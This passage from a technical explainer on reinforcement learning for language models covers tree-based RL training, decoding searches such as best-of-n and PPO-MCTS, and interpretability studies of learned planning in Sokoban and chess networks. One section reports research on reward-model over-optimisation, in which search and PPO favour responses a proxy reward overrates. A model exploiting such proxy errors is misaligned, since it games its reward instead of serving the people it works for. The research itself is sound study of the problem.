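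*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with six ordinary responses to a maths or coding problem. In each one, the program finds the two tokens to which the policy assigned the lowest probability and generates two new endings from each of those points. This gives 30 responses for about the same number of generated tokens as 16 independent ones, because the new responses reuse the openings of the original six.

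The program then gives each step a value, the share of responses passing through it that reach the right answer. The step's reward is its value minus the average for the problem, plus its value minus that of the previous step. Suppose three of the four responses that pass through a step are right, compared with half of those that pass through the previous step and 40% overall. The step gets (0.75 − 0.40) + (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.60. The program divides this by the square root of four, giving 0.30, because the step will appear in four training examples.

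Hou and colleagues' method builds a branching tree, but it chooses where to branch based on the policy's uncertainty rather than each branch's score, so it is a looser kind of search than MCTS. They chose it partly because plain MCTS solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same amount of compute. MCTS generates text in many short steps, which current text-generation software handles poorly.

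*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does use a form of MCTS in training. The policy proposes several next steps in a solution and continues until it reaches final answers, which the program checks. The program passes +1 back through the steps that led to a correct answer. If no answer is correct, it passes −1 back from the wrong answer the policy was most confident about. It then compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the one with the highest priority.

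The table gives average benchmark scores for both methods. The two teams used different sets of benchmarks, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Trained without a tree | Trained with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRL | GLM4, 9 billion parameters | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| TreeRL | Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| TreeRL | Qwen-2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 64.5 | 65.8 |
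| DeepSearch | Nemotron reasoning model, 1.5 billion | 61.8 | 63.0 |

Some of the gain in the TreeRL comparison might come from extra training computation. Both versions generated about the same amount of text, but the version with a tree trained on 480 responses per update, while the other trained on 256.

DeepSearch's comparison controls for computing time. Starting from a model that scored 61.70, DeepSearch reached 62.95 in 330 GPU-hours, while ordinary training reached 61.78 in 326. Running ordinary training for nearly six times as long raised the score only to 62.02. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the original training of that model, but this is misleading because DeepSearch started from the finished model, which had already taken 24,000 GPU-hours to train.

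The team's first version of MCTS lowered the average score to 60.27. It beat the starting model only after they changed how the program updated values and assigned them to individual steps. One search tree also took about 18 minutes on very hard problems with the settings the team chose, so they searched only on problems that the model usually failed and stored correct solutions to reuse.

A tree can also reduce the computation needed to generate responses. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a method called TreePO reuses the computation for shared openings and reduces the total by up to 43%. *SIPO* (2026) describes a way to use trees with agents that look up information with a search tool. The scheme starts with $M$ attempts at a question. In each of $L$ rounds, it picks $K$ segments that were surprising under the policy and generates $B$ alternatives to each, which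 gives $M + LKB$ complete attempts.

*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) adds a tree to PPO. The policy first writes ordinary responses. The program then uses the value network to estimate where in a response a new ending would bring the largest improvement, and the policy writes new endings from that point. Here the value network helps direct a search, which it never does in standard PPO.

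Branching can skew the policy gradient. If three endings share one opening, summing over the tokens counts the endings three times as heavily as in ordinary sampling. Lu and colleagues correct for this by giving each ending a weight of one third. They tested the correction by adding as many as 15 extra endings and measuring how far the average gradient was from one computed with independent responses. The relative error rose from 0.13 to 0.49 without the weights, but stayed at about 0.13 with them.

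The correction is exact only if the program decides where to branch before it sees how the endings turn out. A useful search has to respond to results, so it brings back some bias. Lu and colleagues accept this bias in return for finding more of the rare responses that earn a high reward. With the same rollout budget as PPO, their method raised average accuracy by 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points on four Qwen3 models. They used no search at inference, so the gains came from what the policy had learned in training.

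These language-model experiments all rewarded correct answers, not responses that people preferred. A developer could use a reward model to score the branches, but it isn't clear that the gains would carry over. A search that is better at finding high-scoring responses would probably also be better at finding those the reward model overrates.

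## Does a PPO-trained model search when it answers?

After PPO training, a developer needs only the policy to generate text, so the reward model, the reference model and the value network can be switched off. Whether the system searches depends on its decoding method, the procedure that turns the policy's probabilities into text. The usual methods don't search, but a developer can add one that does.

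### One token at a time

Suppose the policy gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. There are three common ways to pick one:

- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, here the first.
- **Temperature sampling** raises each probability to the power $1/T$, rescales the results to sum to 1, and draws at random. With $T = 0.5$ the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.
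- **Top-p sampling** keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches $p$, and draws from that set. With $p = 0.9$ it drops the fourth token and draws from the others with probabilities of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

In each case the program appends the token and runs the network again. It never compares two continuations or removes a token. The policy might later write that it made a mistake, but the mistaken words stay in the text.

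Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) write in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO, with greedy or top-p decoding. Such a system contains no explicit search, though the network itself may have learned to search.

### Beam search, best-of-n and MCTS

Greedy decoding can miss even the policy's most probable response. Suppose a response starts with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4), and the most probable ending has a probability of 0.4 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces a response with probability 0.24, but the most probable response starts with "A" and has probability 0.36. A beam search that keeps two partial responses would extend both openings and find the more probable response.

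Beam search, best-of-n and MCTS all compare alternatives, but at different points and usually by different scores.

| Method | What the program compares | Usual score | When the score affects generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | A few partial responses | Probability under the policy | At every token |
| Best-of-n | $n$ finished responses | The reward model's score | Only once all the responses are finished |
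| MCTS | Branches of a tree | Predicted reward plus an exploration bonus | In every simulation before a token is chosen |

### Best-of-n as an alternative to PPO

Best-of-n is the simplest search for PPO's objective, a high reward without moving far from the reference model. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Best-of-2 returns A only if both draws are A, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It returns C if either draw is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The remaining 0.32 is the probability of B. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

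Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula, assuming that no two responses have the same reward:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, as Beirami and colleagues proved. Researchers had commonly treated this bound as the exact value. For $n = 2$ the bound is 0.19, but the true divergence in this example is about 0.10. The two differ because the model often draws A twice, and the second A adds no new option. As $n$ grows, best-of-n returns C almost every time, so the true divergence can't exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, while the bound keeps growing.

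The error is negligible for long responses, because a model almost never writes the same long response twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 16$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this bound is less than 0.0005.

Best-of-n also earns nearly as much reward as any policy can at the same divergence. In the three-response example, best-of-2 averages 0.70, and the best policy with the same divergence averages 0.72. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows a similar result for win rates. As ranked by the same reward, best-of-n beats a single draw with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 67% for $n = 2$ and 94% for $n = 16$. The best policy with the same divergence would raise that win rate by less than one percentage point.

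The two methods differ most in when they use computation. PPO uses extra computation once, in training, and then generates one response per question, while best-of-n needs no training of the policy but generates n responses to every question. InstructGPT's PPO run used 256,000 sampled responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per question, so it would pass that total after about 17,000 questions. Each response takes more computation in training, because the program also has to compute gradients, so best-of-16 would need more questions to match PPO's total computation, but a busy service would probably still receive that many quickly.

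Best-of-n evaluates candidate answers to the actual question, whereas a PPO-trained policy relies on what it learned from other prompts. Developers can also combine search and training. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta used best-of-n to select responses for fine-tuning Llama 2. The fine-tuned model can then write that kind of response without generating and comparing several candidates.

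A variant called blockwise best-of-n comes closer to tree search. The program samples several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there. This generally reaches trade-offs between reward and divergence similar to those of ordinary best-of-n with an $n$ ten times smaller, but it requires a way to score unfinished text.

### Over-optimisation by search and by training

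Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

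The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the team fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient) that differ between the two methods. A larger $\beta$ means an earlier fall. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

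PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. This doesn't show that PPO is safer at a given divergence, because divergence grows differently in the two methods. In best-of-n it grows with $\log n$, so even best-of-60,000 has a divergence of only about 10, whereas in PPO it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of the changes PPO makes may also add divergence without affecting reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much alike. PPO had the larger gap between the two scores at first, but reached a higher gold score at its peak.

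Part of the gap comes from noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality. This kind of noise shrinks the gains but never reverses them. The gold score falls only if the reward model misjudges unfamiliar text. It might, for example, have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get very long. Gao and colleagues think such errors cause most of the decline.

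Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping PPO early. This seems at odds with the stabilising effect that Zheng and colleagues reported, but the team warns that the result could depend heavily on its settings. The experiments also miss any errors that human labellers would make, because the labels came from the gold model.

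Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that the formula described these methods well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

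$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and picking it takes a divergence of about $\log N$, so the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those, however large $K$ is.

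Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, but $\log M$ did nearly as well. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting samples from the reference model, so it is still unclear whether the rule holds for policies trained with PPO.

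Tree search has the same weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that most methods based on MCTS aim to maximise a fixed reward without allowing for errors in the reward model.

### Adding tree search to a PPO-trained policy

PPO's value network scores unfinished responses, so it could guide a tree search, but developers usually discard it after training. Liu and colleagues kept the network and combined it with the policy in a decoding method called PPO-MCTS.

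To choose each token, the program runs between 10 and 50 simulations and picks based on the visit counts, as AlphaZero does for moves. The policy proposes likely next tokens, and the value network scores the resulting partial responses. One test was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative sentence. After searching a few steps ahead, the program chose "person", which led to a positive one.

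The search subtracts PPO's per-token KL penalty from the value of each branch, so it doesn't rank branches by the reward model's score alone. Liu and colleagues also had to change the starting value $Q$ that MCTS gives to untried tokens. A standard search starts $Q$ at zero, but PPO's value predictions can be in the tens. Suppose the branches tried so far have a value of 10 and an untried token has a probability of 0.05. With the team's exploration constant of 8, the token's bonus after 50 simulations is $8 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 2.8$. If $Q$ starts at zero, the token's total score is only 2.8, so the search wouldn't try it. PPO-MCTS starts $Q$ at the value of the parent, the text before the token, which raises the score to 12.8, high enough for the search to try the token.

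The team compared PPO-MCTS with top-p sampling from the same policy on four tasks. On two of them it also tried best-of-n, using the value network to select one of 50 samples for sentiment and one of 20 for toxicity.

| Task and measure | Policy alone | Best-of-n | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue negative text positively (success rate) | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Continue positive text negatively (success rate) | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
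| Avoid toxic text (average toxicity of the worst of 25 samples) | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Write useful facts for a question-answering model (its accuracy) | 58.7% | – | 59.1% |
| Reply helpfully and harmlessly in a chat (average reward) | 1.72 | – | 1.75 |

The sentiment gains of 34 and 26 points are large. Human raters also found the searched text closer to the requested sentiment, by 49% to 27% for positive text and 47% to 29% for negative. But they more often judged the plain policy's text to be on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive text and 50% to 30% for negative.

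The chatbot task is the closest to ordinary RLHF, since its reward model was trained on human comparisons of dialogues. Search raised the human win rate by only 5 points on that task. The sentiment task used a classifier as its reward, and its continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so its results may be weak evidence of how much search would help a chatbot.

Best-of-n looks weak in the table partly because a value network is bad at evaluating finished responses. When best-of-n used the sentiment classifier to select a response instead, it succeeded 72.2% of the time on positive text. PPO-MCTS still did much better, without using the classifier during decoding.

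Longer training came closer to matching PPO-MCTS. The original policy, trained for 100 PPO steps, had a success rate of 52.4%. Training for 500 steps in total raised the rate to 75.5%, and training for 1,000 raised it to 86.3%, almost the same as PPO-MCTS, though the text was less fluent by an automatic measure. Adding PPO-MCTS to either of the longer-trained policies raised the rate to 96.2%.

Each simulation in the search runs both the policy and the value network, so 50 simulations per token make generation roughly 100 times slower. Reusing parts of the tree for the next token saves some of that time. On the sentiment task, a developer could get most of the benefit by training the model more beforehand, instead of running the search for every question.

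### Why search can still improve a trained policy

The large sentiment gains from adding search suggest that the policy wasn't finding the best continuations by itself, since another search should add little if PPO had already built a thorough one into the policy. The gains don't rule out a weaker search inside the network, because a stronger search can improve on a weaker one. In the Hex experiments, networks trained to imitate tree search still played much better when the program also ran the search.

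A gain in reward from search also doesn't mean that PPO stopped short of its optimum. In the three-response example with a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy earns an average reward of 1.02. Applying best-of-2 to that policy raises the average to 1.48, but it also increases the divergence from the reference model, and the score on the full objective falls from 0.68 to 0.52. The KL penalty makes the optimal policy spread its probability over several responses, so a search that looks only at reward can always increase the reward further.

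### Reading a language model as a Q-function

Some theoretical work seems to bring plain generation and search closer together. Rafailov and colleagues interpret a DPO-trained policy as a Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect from choosing a particular token now and acting optimally afterwards. For the policy that maximises the RLHF objective,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

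Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of the text so far, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, and $Q^*$ includes the reference model's log-probabilities as well as the reward. A token's log-probability therefore includes a prediction of how good the full response will be.

In one example, a DPO-trained model was given a summary of a post about a job offer, with the salary changed from 38k to 250k and the position wrongly described as a management one. The difference between the model's log-probabilities and the reference model's identified the wrong words, even though training had only compared whole summaries. This was a single illustration rather than a systematic test.

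The equation also connects two kinds of search. Combining it with the definition of $Q^*$ gives, for each token,

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) = \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Adding this up over a sequence of tokens cancels all the values except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

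A reward-guided search would maximise the left side, which is the reward collected so far plus the predicted value of the rest, with a term for staying close to the reference model. On the right, $V^*(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so the continuation that maximises the left side is the one to which the optimal policy assigns the highest probability. A beam search over the policy's probabilities can therefore replace a search with a separate value network.

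Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Keeping five partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation, which the theory predicts if beam search is searching over a learned reward.

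Ordinary sampling is still not a search. The result equates two procedures that compare continuations, and sampling doesn't compare any. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the sum of the reward and the reference log-probability is −0.36 for A, −0.61 for B and −0.30 for C, so a reward-guided search always returns C, as does a search for the optimal policy's most probable response. Sampling from that policy returns C 37% of the time.

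The Q-function reading also doesn't distinguish RLHF models from other language models. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is an optimal Q-function for some reward, which must include models with no preference training. Their result does show that a policy can take later tokens into account without simulating them, because training can store the forecast in the token probabilities.

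### Training a model to imitate a search

In *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) try to train a network to reproduce the results of a search. They train a second language model alongside a DPO policy to match the probabilities that a formula by Grill and colleagues would give, which approximate AlphaZero's visit counts. The method learns from preference pairs and needs no value network.

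On a dataset of human-preferred dialogues, the second model scored 69.1% for agreement with people's choices, compared with 59.4% for DPO and 67.3% for the best rival method. With that test's settings, the team's decoding formula reduces to ordinary sampling from the second model. The name "implicit tree search" refers to the probabilities the model learned to approximate, and the program builds no tree.

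The maths experiments are less clear-cut. The method solved 53.2% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 51.9% for an AlphaZero-like search. But both averaged 561 tokens per problem, while a single greedy solution took 98, so the decoding procedure presumably still explored several continuations.

Another version samples eight responses to each test prompt and updates the second model's weights before it answers. This is close to policy gradient search for a chatbot, and it does involve explicit work on the specific question. On Game24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, it solved 73.2% of puzzles, compared with 71.3% for the corresponding version of MCTS. In both versions, the search-like behaviour comes from a training method that was designed to produce it and isn't part of standard PPO.

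### Search in deployed products

Users see one reply whether or not the software compared several first, so evidence of search in a product has to come from the developer's account of how it serves the model.

Saying that a product explores answers "in parallel" doesn't specify how it uses them. The program might score the samples with a reward model, take a majority vote or build a tree. Chen and colleagues report that on grade-school maths, one greedy solution was right 41.4% of the time, a majority vote over several samples 46.8%, and selection by a reward model 52.3%. All three used ordinary sampling or greedy decoding to write each solution, and only the code around the model differed.

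## Can training without search produce a network that searches internally?

A network may have learned to search internally even if the code that runs it samples one token at a time without searching. A policy gradient raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, whatever computation inside the network produced them. If comparing several futures before acting would earn the network more reward, training can strengthen the weights that make the comparison, even though the training program never compares futures itself. Whether this happens depends on the task and on what the network can compute.

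### A network that adapts with frozen weights

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2, and every so often the two probabilities switch.

First, suppose a network has no memory or input and only gives each arm a probability. If REINFORCE trains it while the left arm is better, it might end up choosing left 99% of the time. If we then freeze the weights and swap the arms' rewards, it keeps choosing left at the same rate, and its average reward drops from 0.79 to 0.21. If we resume training, the network adapts slowly at first because the expected gradient on the right arm's logit is small. That gradient is the right arm's probability times the gap between its reward and the average, or about 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.006. It would be 0.15 if both arms were equally probable.

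A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, called a hidden state, from one step to the next. Suppose it also receives its last choice and the reward that followed, and the same algorithm trains it on many runs in which the arms switch at unpredictable times. After training, its weights are frozen and only its hidden state changes, yet it can keep choosing the left arm while that arm gives rewards, then move to the right arm when a switch brings a few zeros.

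If the left arm is 99% likely to be the better one, the network should move to the right arm after four zeros in a row. The odds in favour of left start at 99 to 1. A zero from the left arm is four times as likely if left is the worse arm, so each zero divides the odds by four. They fall to about 25, 6.2, 1.5 and then 0.39, which favours the right arm. (Allowing for another switch during those pulls changes the numbers slightly.) A network could do this by storing one number, the logarithm of the odds, and adding or subtracting $\log 4$ after each result.

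So a model-free training algorithm doesn't guarantee a model-free network. REINFORCE has no model of the slot machine, but it can produce a network that keeps something like a model of it and adapts when the machine changes. Training has created a second, much faster learning procedure inside the network.

The network updates one estimate from past rewards and picks the arm that the estimate favours. This isn't tree search, because the network doesn't compare sequences of future pulls. Looking ahead wouldn't help it, since both arms give the same information about which is better and no pull affects the arms' later rewards. Testing for learned look-ahead requires a task in which an early move can ruin a later one.

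### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

Sokoban is such a task. The player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of its neighbours. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation it has started.

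Neither the network nor the training program contained a search procedure or a built-in model of the game. The training algorithm was IMPALA, an actor-critic method with a correction called V-trace. Like PPO, it is a policy-gradient method that uses a value network and importance sampling, but it doesn't use PPO's clipped objective.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. I2A, an architecture designed to simulate possible futures, solved 84% in the same set-up. DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, which was more than it had been trained on.

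Guez and colleagues then tested whether the network could use extra time. They forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, didn't improve. So the architecture mattered as well as the training algorithm.

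These tests measure behaviour, and the team deliberately defined planning by behaviour. Extra steps could help for a reason other than planning, such as giving information more time to spread across the board.

### Pacing before the first push

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) with the same algorithm and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points and finishing a level earns 10, so a four-step circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points.

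The team suspected that the agent was buying time to compute, and several results support this:

- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level. When the agent had to stand still for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared.
- When the team replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
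- When the team retrained the network with a lower penalty for standing still than for moving, it stood still more, and the total number of steps it spent in circles or standing still hardly changed.

The team also measured what happened inside the network during a circle. They trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads the network's internal activations, to predict which way the agent would later push a box from each square. The probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure where 100% is perfect, was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step in circles and 0.60 otherwise. So the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster while it paced.

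Some circles were probably accidents, since the two distributions of improvement overlap. Nobody programmed the circling or rewarded it directly. It emerged because the network finishes levels more easily when it has longer to compute before an irreversible push.

### What would show that a network plans

A probe can accurately predict an agent's moves even if the agent doesn't plan. The network might contain the information without using it to act, or the probe might work out the answer from the board by itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. This matches the earlier definition of decision-time planning, except that it doesn't require an explicit model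 of the environment.

To find the plans, the team trained two kinds of probe on a DRC(3,3) agent that had also learned through IMPALA. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both could also predict "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so it couldn't do much computation itself. Both kinds did far better than probes that read the board directly.

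The team also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves in order. Probes for "the action three steps from now" and similar quantities did only slightly better than probes that read the board, so the agent seems to store its plan as directions tied to places on the board instead.

Decoding the arrows after each internal pass showed plans taking shape. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once, until they met. In some levels the network first marked a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box went to which target. These examples are the main evidence for the second criterion, evaluation, but they are qualitative. A path may have changed because the network predicted a bad outcome, but the examples can't prove that.

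The evidence for the third criterion is much stronger. The team designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's activations by adding the probe's pattern for "never" on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The edits concerned the agent's route in one set of 200 levels and a box's route in another. As a control, the team made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained probes.

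| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied a lot between runs, but the trained patterns clearly worked better, especially in the third layer. The edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocked a corridor that the agent needed to enter. The agent solved most of these levels when given extra time, but none without it. Some edits to the plan let it solve levels without the extra time.

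Bush and colleagues used simple handmade levels. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box in 82.5% of cases, counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box.

### How the network builds a path

These experiments show that the network has a plan and uses it, but not how it makes the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026).

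The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number per square. The team found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store planned movements. A high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. To check this, the team erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

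The network builds a path in stages. If a row of four squares has a box on the first and a target on the fourth, the box needs to go right three times. In an idealised version, one set of weights detects the box and the target and marks "push right" on the first and third squares. Another set, the plan extension kernels, copies a mark from each square to the next one in the same direction, which fills in the second square and completes the path. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

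The extension kernels contain part of a transition model of the game. To extend a path correctly, the weights have to encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. The network also puts negative numbers at walls, where a box can't go. The model is only partial because it describes local movements and doesn't generate the complete next board.

The same kernels let the network backtrack. When a path hits a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the path and weakens it, until an alternative at an earlier junction becomes stronger. To test this, the team used a level where the first path ran into a dead end and forced the numbers at the wall to be positive. The network stopped backtracking and planned a route straight through the wall.

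If two paths remain possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the paths divide, until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both channels were active at first, and one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. After the team removed the connections between the two channels, both stayed active.

The description was accurate enough to improve the network without retraining it. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 made long paths more stable, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. To run the network on the larger board, the team had to replace its final layers with a simple probe.

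### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) did not search. They defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They saw the network revise its plan but found no sign that it held several plans at once, and no number representing how good each plan was. Extra thinking time also wasn't most helpful on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions.

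The later work answers the first of these objections by showing that competing paths are active at the same time. The second is harder to settle. Taufeeque and colleagues think the strength of a path's activations works a bit like a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network uses it to choose between paths. But the activations don't reflect how long a path is, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. The network tends to choose short paths because they usually connect first. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

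It seems fair to call this a specialised kind of search, since the network proposes alternatives, rejects those that fail and picks one of the rest. It differs a lot from MCTS, which builds a tree of complete positions and averages the results of repeated simulations. The network instead extends many paths in parallel on a map of the board. If training does produce search inside a network, researchers who look only for familiar algorithms could miss it.

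### What carries over to PPO and language models

All the Sokoban agents whose internals these teams examined were trained with IMPALA, not PPO. The two methods are closely related, and PPO's clipped objective seems unlikely to prevent a network from learning to plan, but these experiments don't test that. Guez and colleagues found that DRC also learns well with A3C, another actor-critic method, so the result probably doesn't depend on a detail of IMPALA.

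The task matters more, because it gave the agents an unusually strong incentive to look ahead. They trained on up to 900,000 different levels, too many to memorise easily, and a single careless push could lose them the main reward. Preference training doesn't obviously provide as strong an incentive, because a policy can often get a good score by writing in a style that the reward model favours.

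The network also suits the task unusually well. Its memory is a map of the board, which it updates repeatedly before each move. With only 1.29 million parameters, it is small enough for researchers to inspect every channel by hand. Planning may not require repeating the layers. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a DRC with nine layers and a single pass per move, and preliminary signs in a 24-block network with no memory, where the plan seemed to improve from one layer to the next. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

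The detailed account of path channels comes from one trained network, though Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four others. All of these networks started from random weights, whereas a language model starts RLHF after extensive pretraining, so any planning inside it might have developed before RLHF.

### Chess networks that learned from a search

Researchers have also found look-ahead in a much larger network, the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). This network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that represents each square of the board much as a language model represents a token. The researchers switched off the tree search that normally uses it, so the network chose each move in a single pass. Its rating on the chess site Lichess was still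 over 2600.

The team used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version didn't. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. To find where the network stored information about the player's second move, the team made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the network's computation on the original.

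In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the player's later move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, the most influential square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

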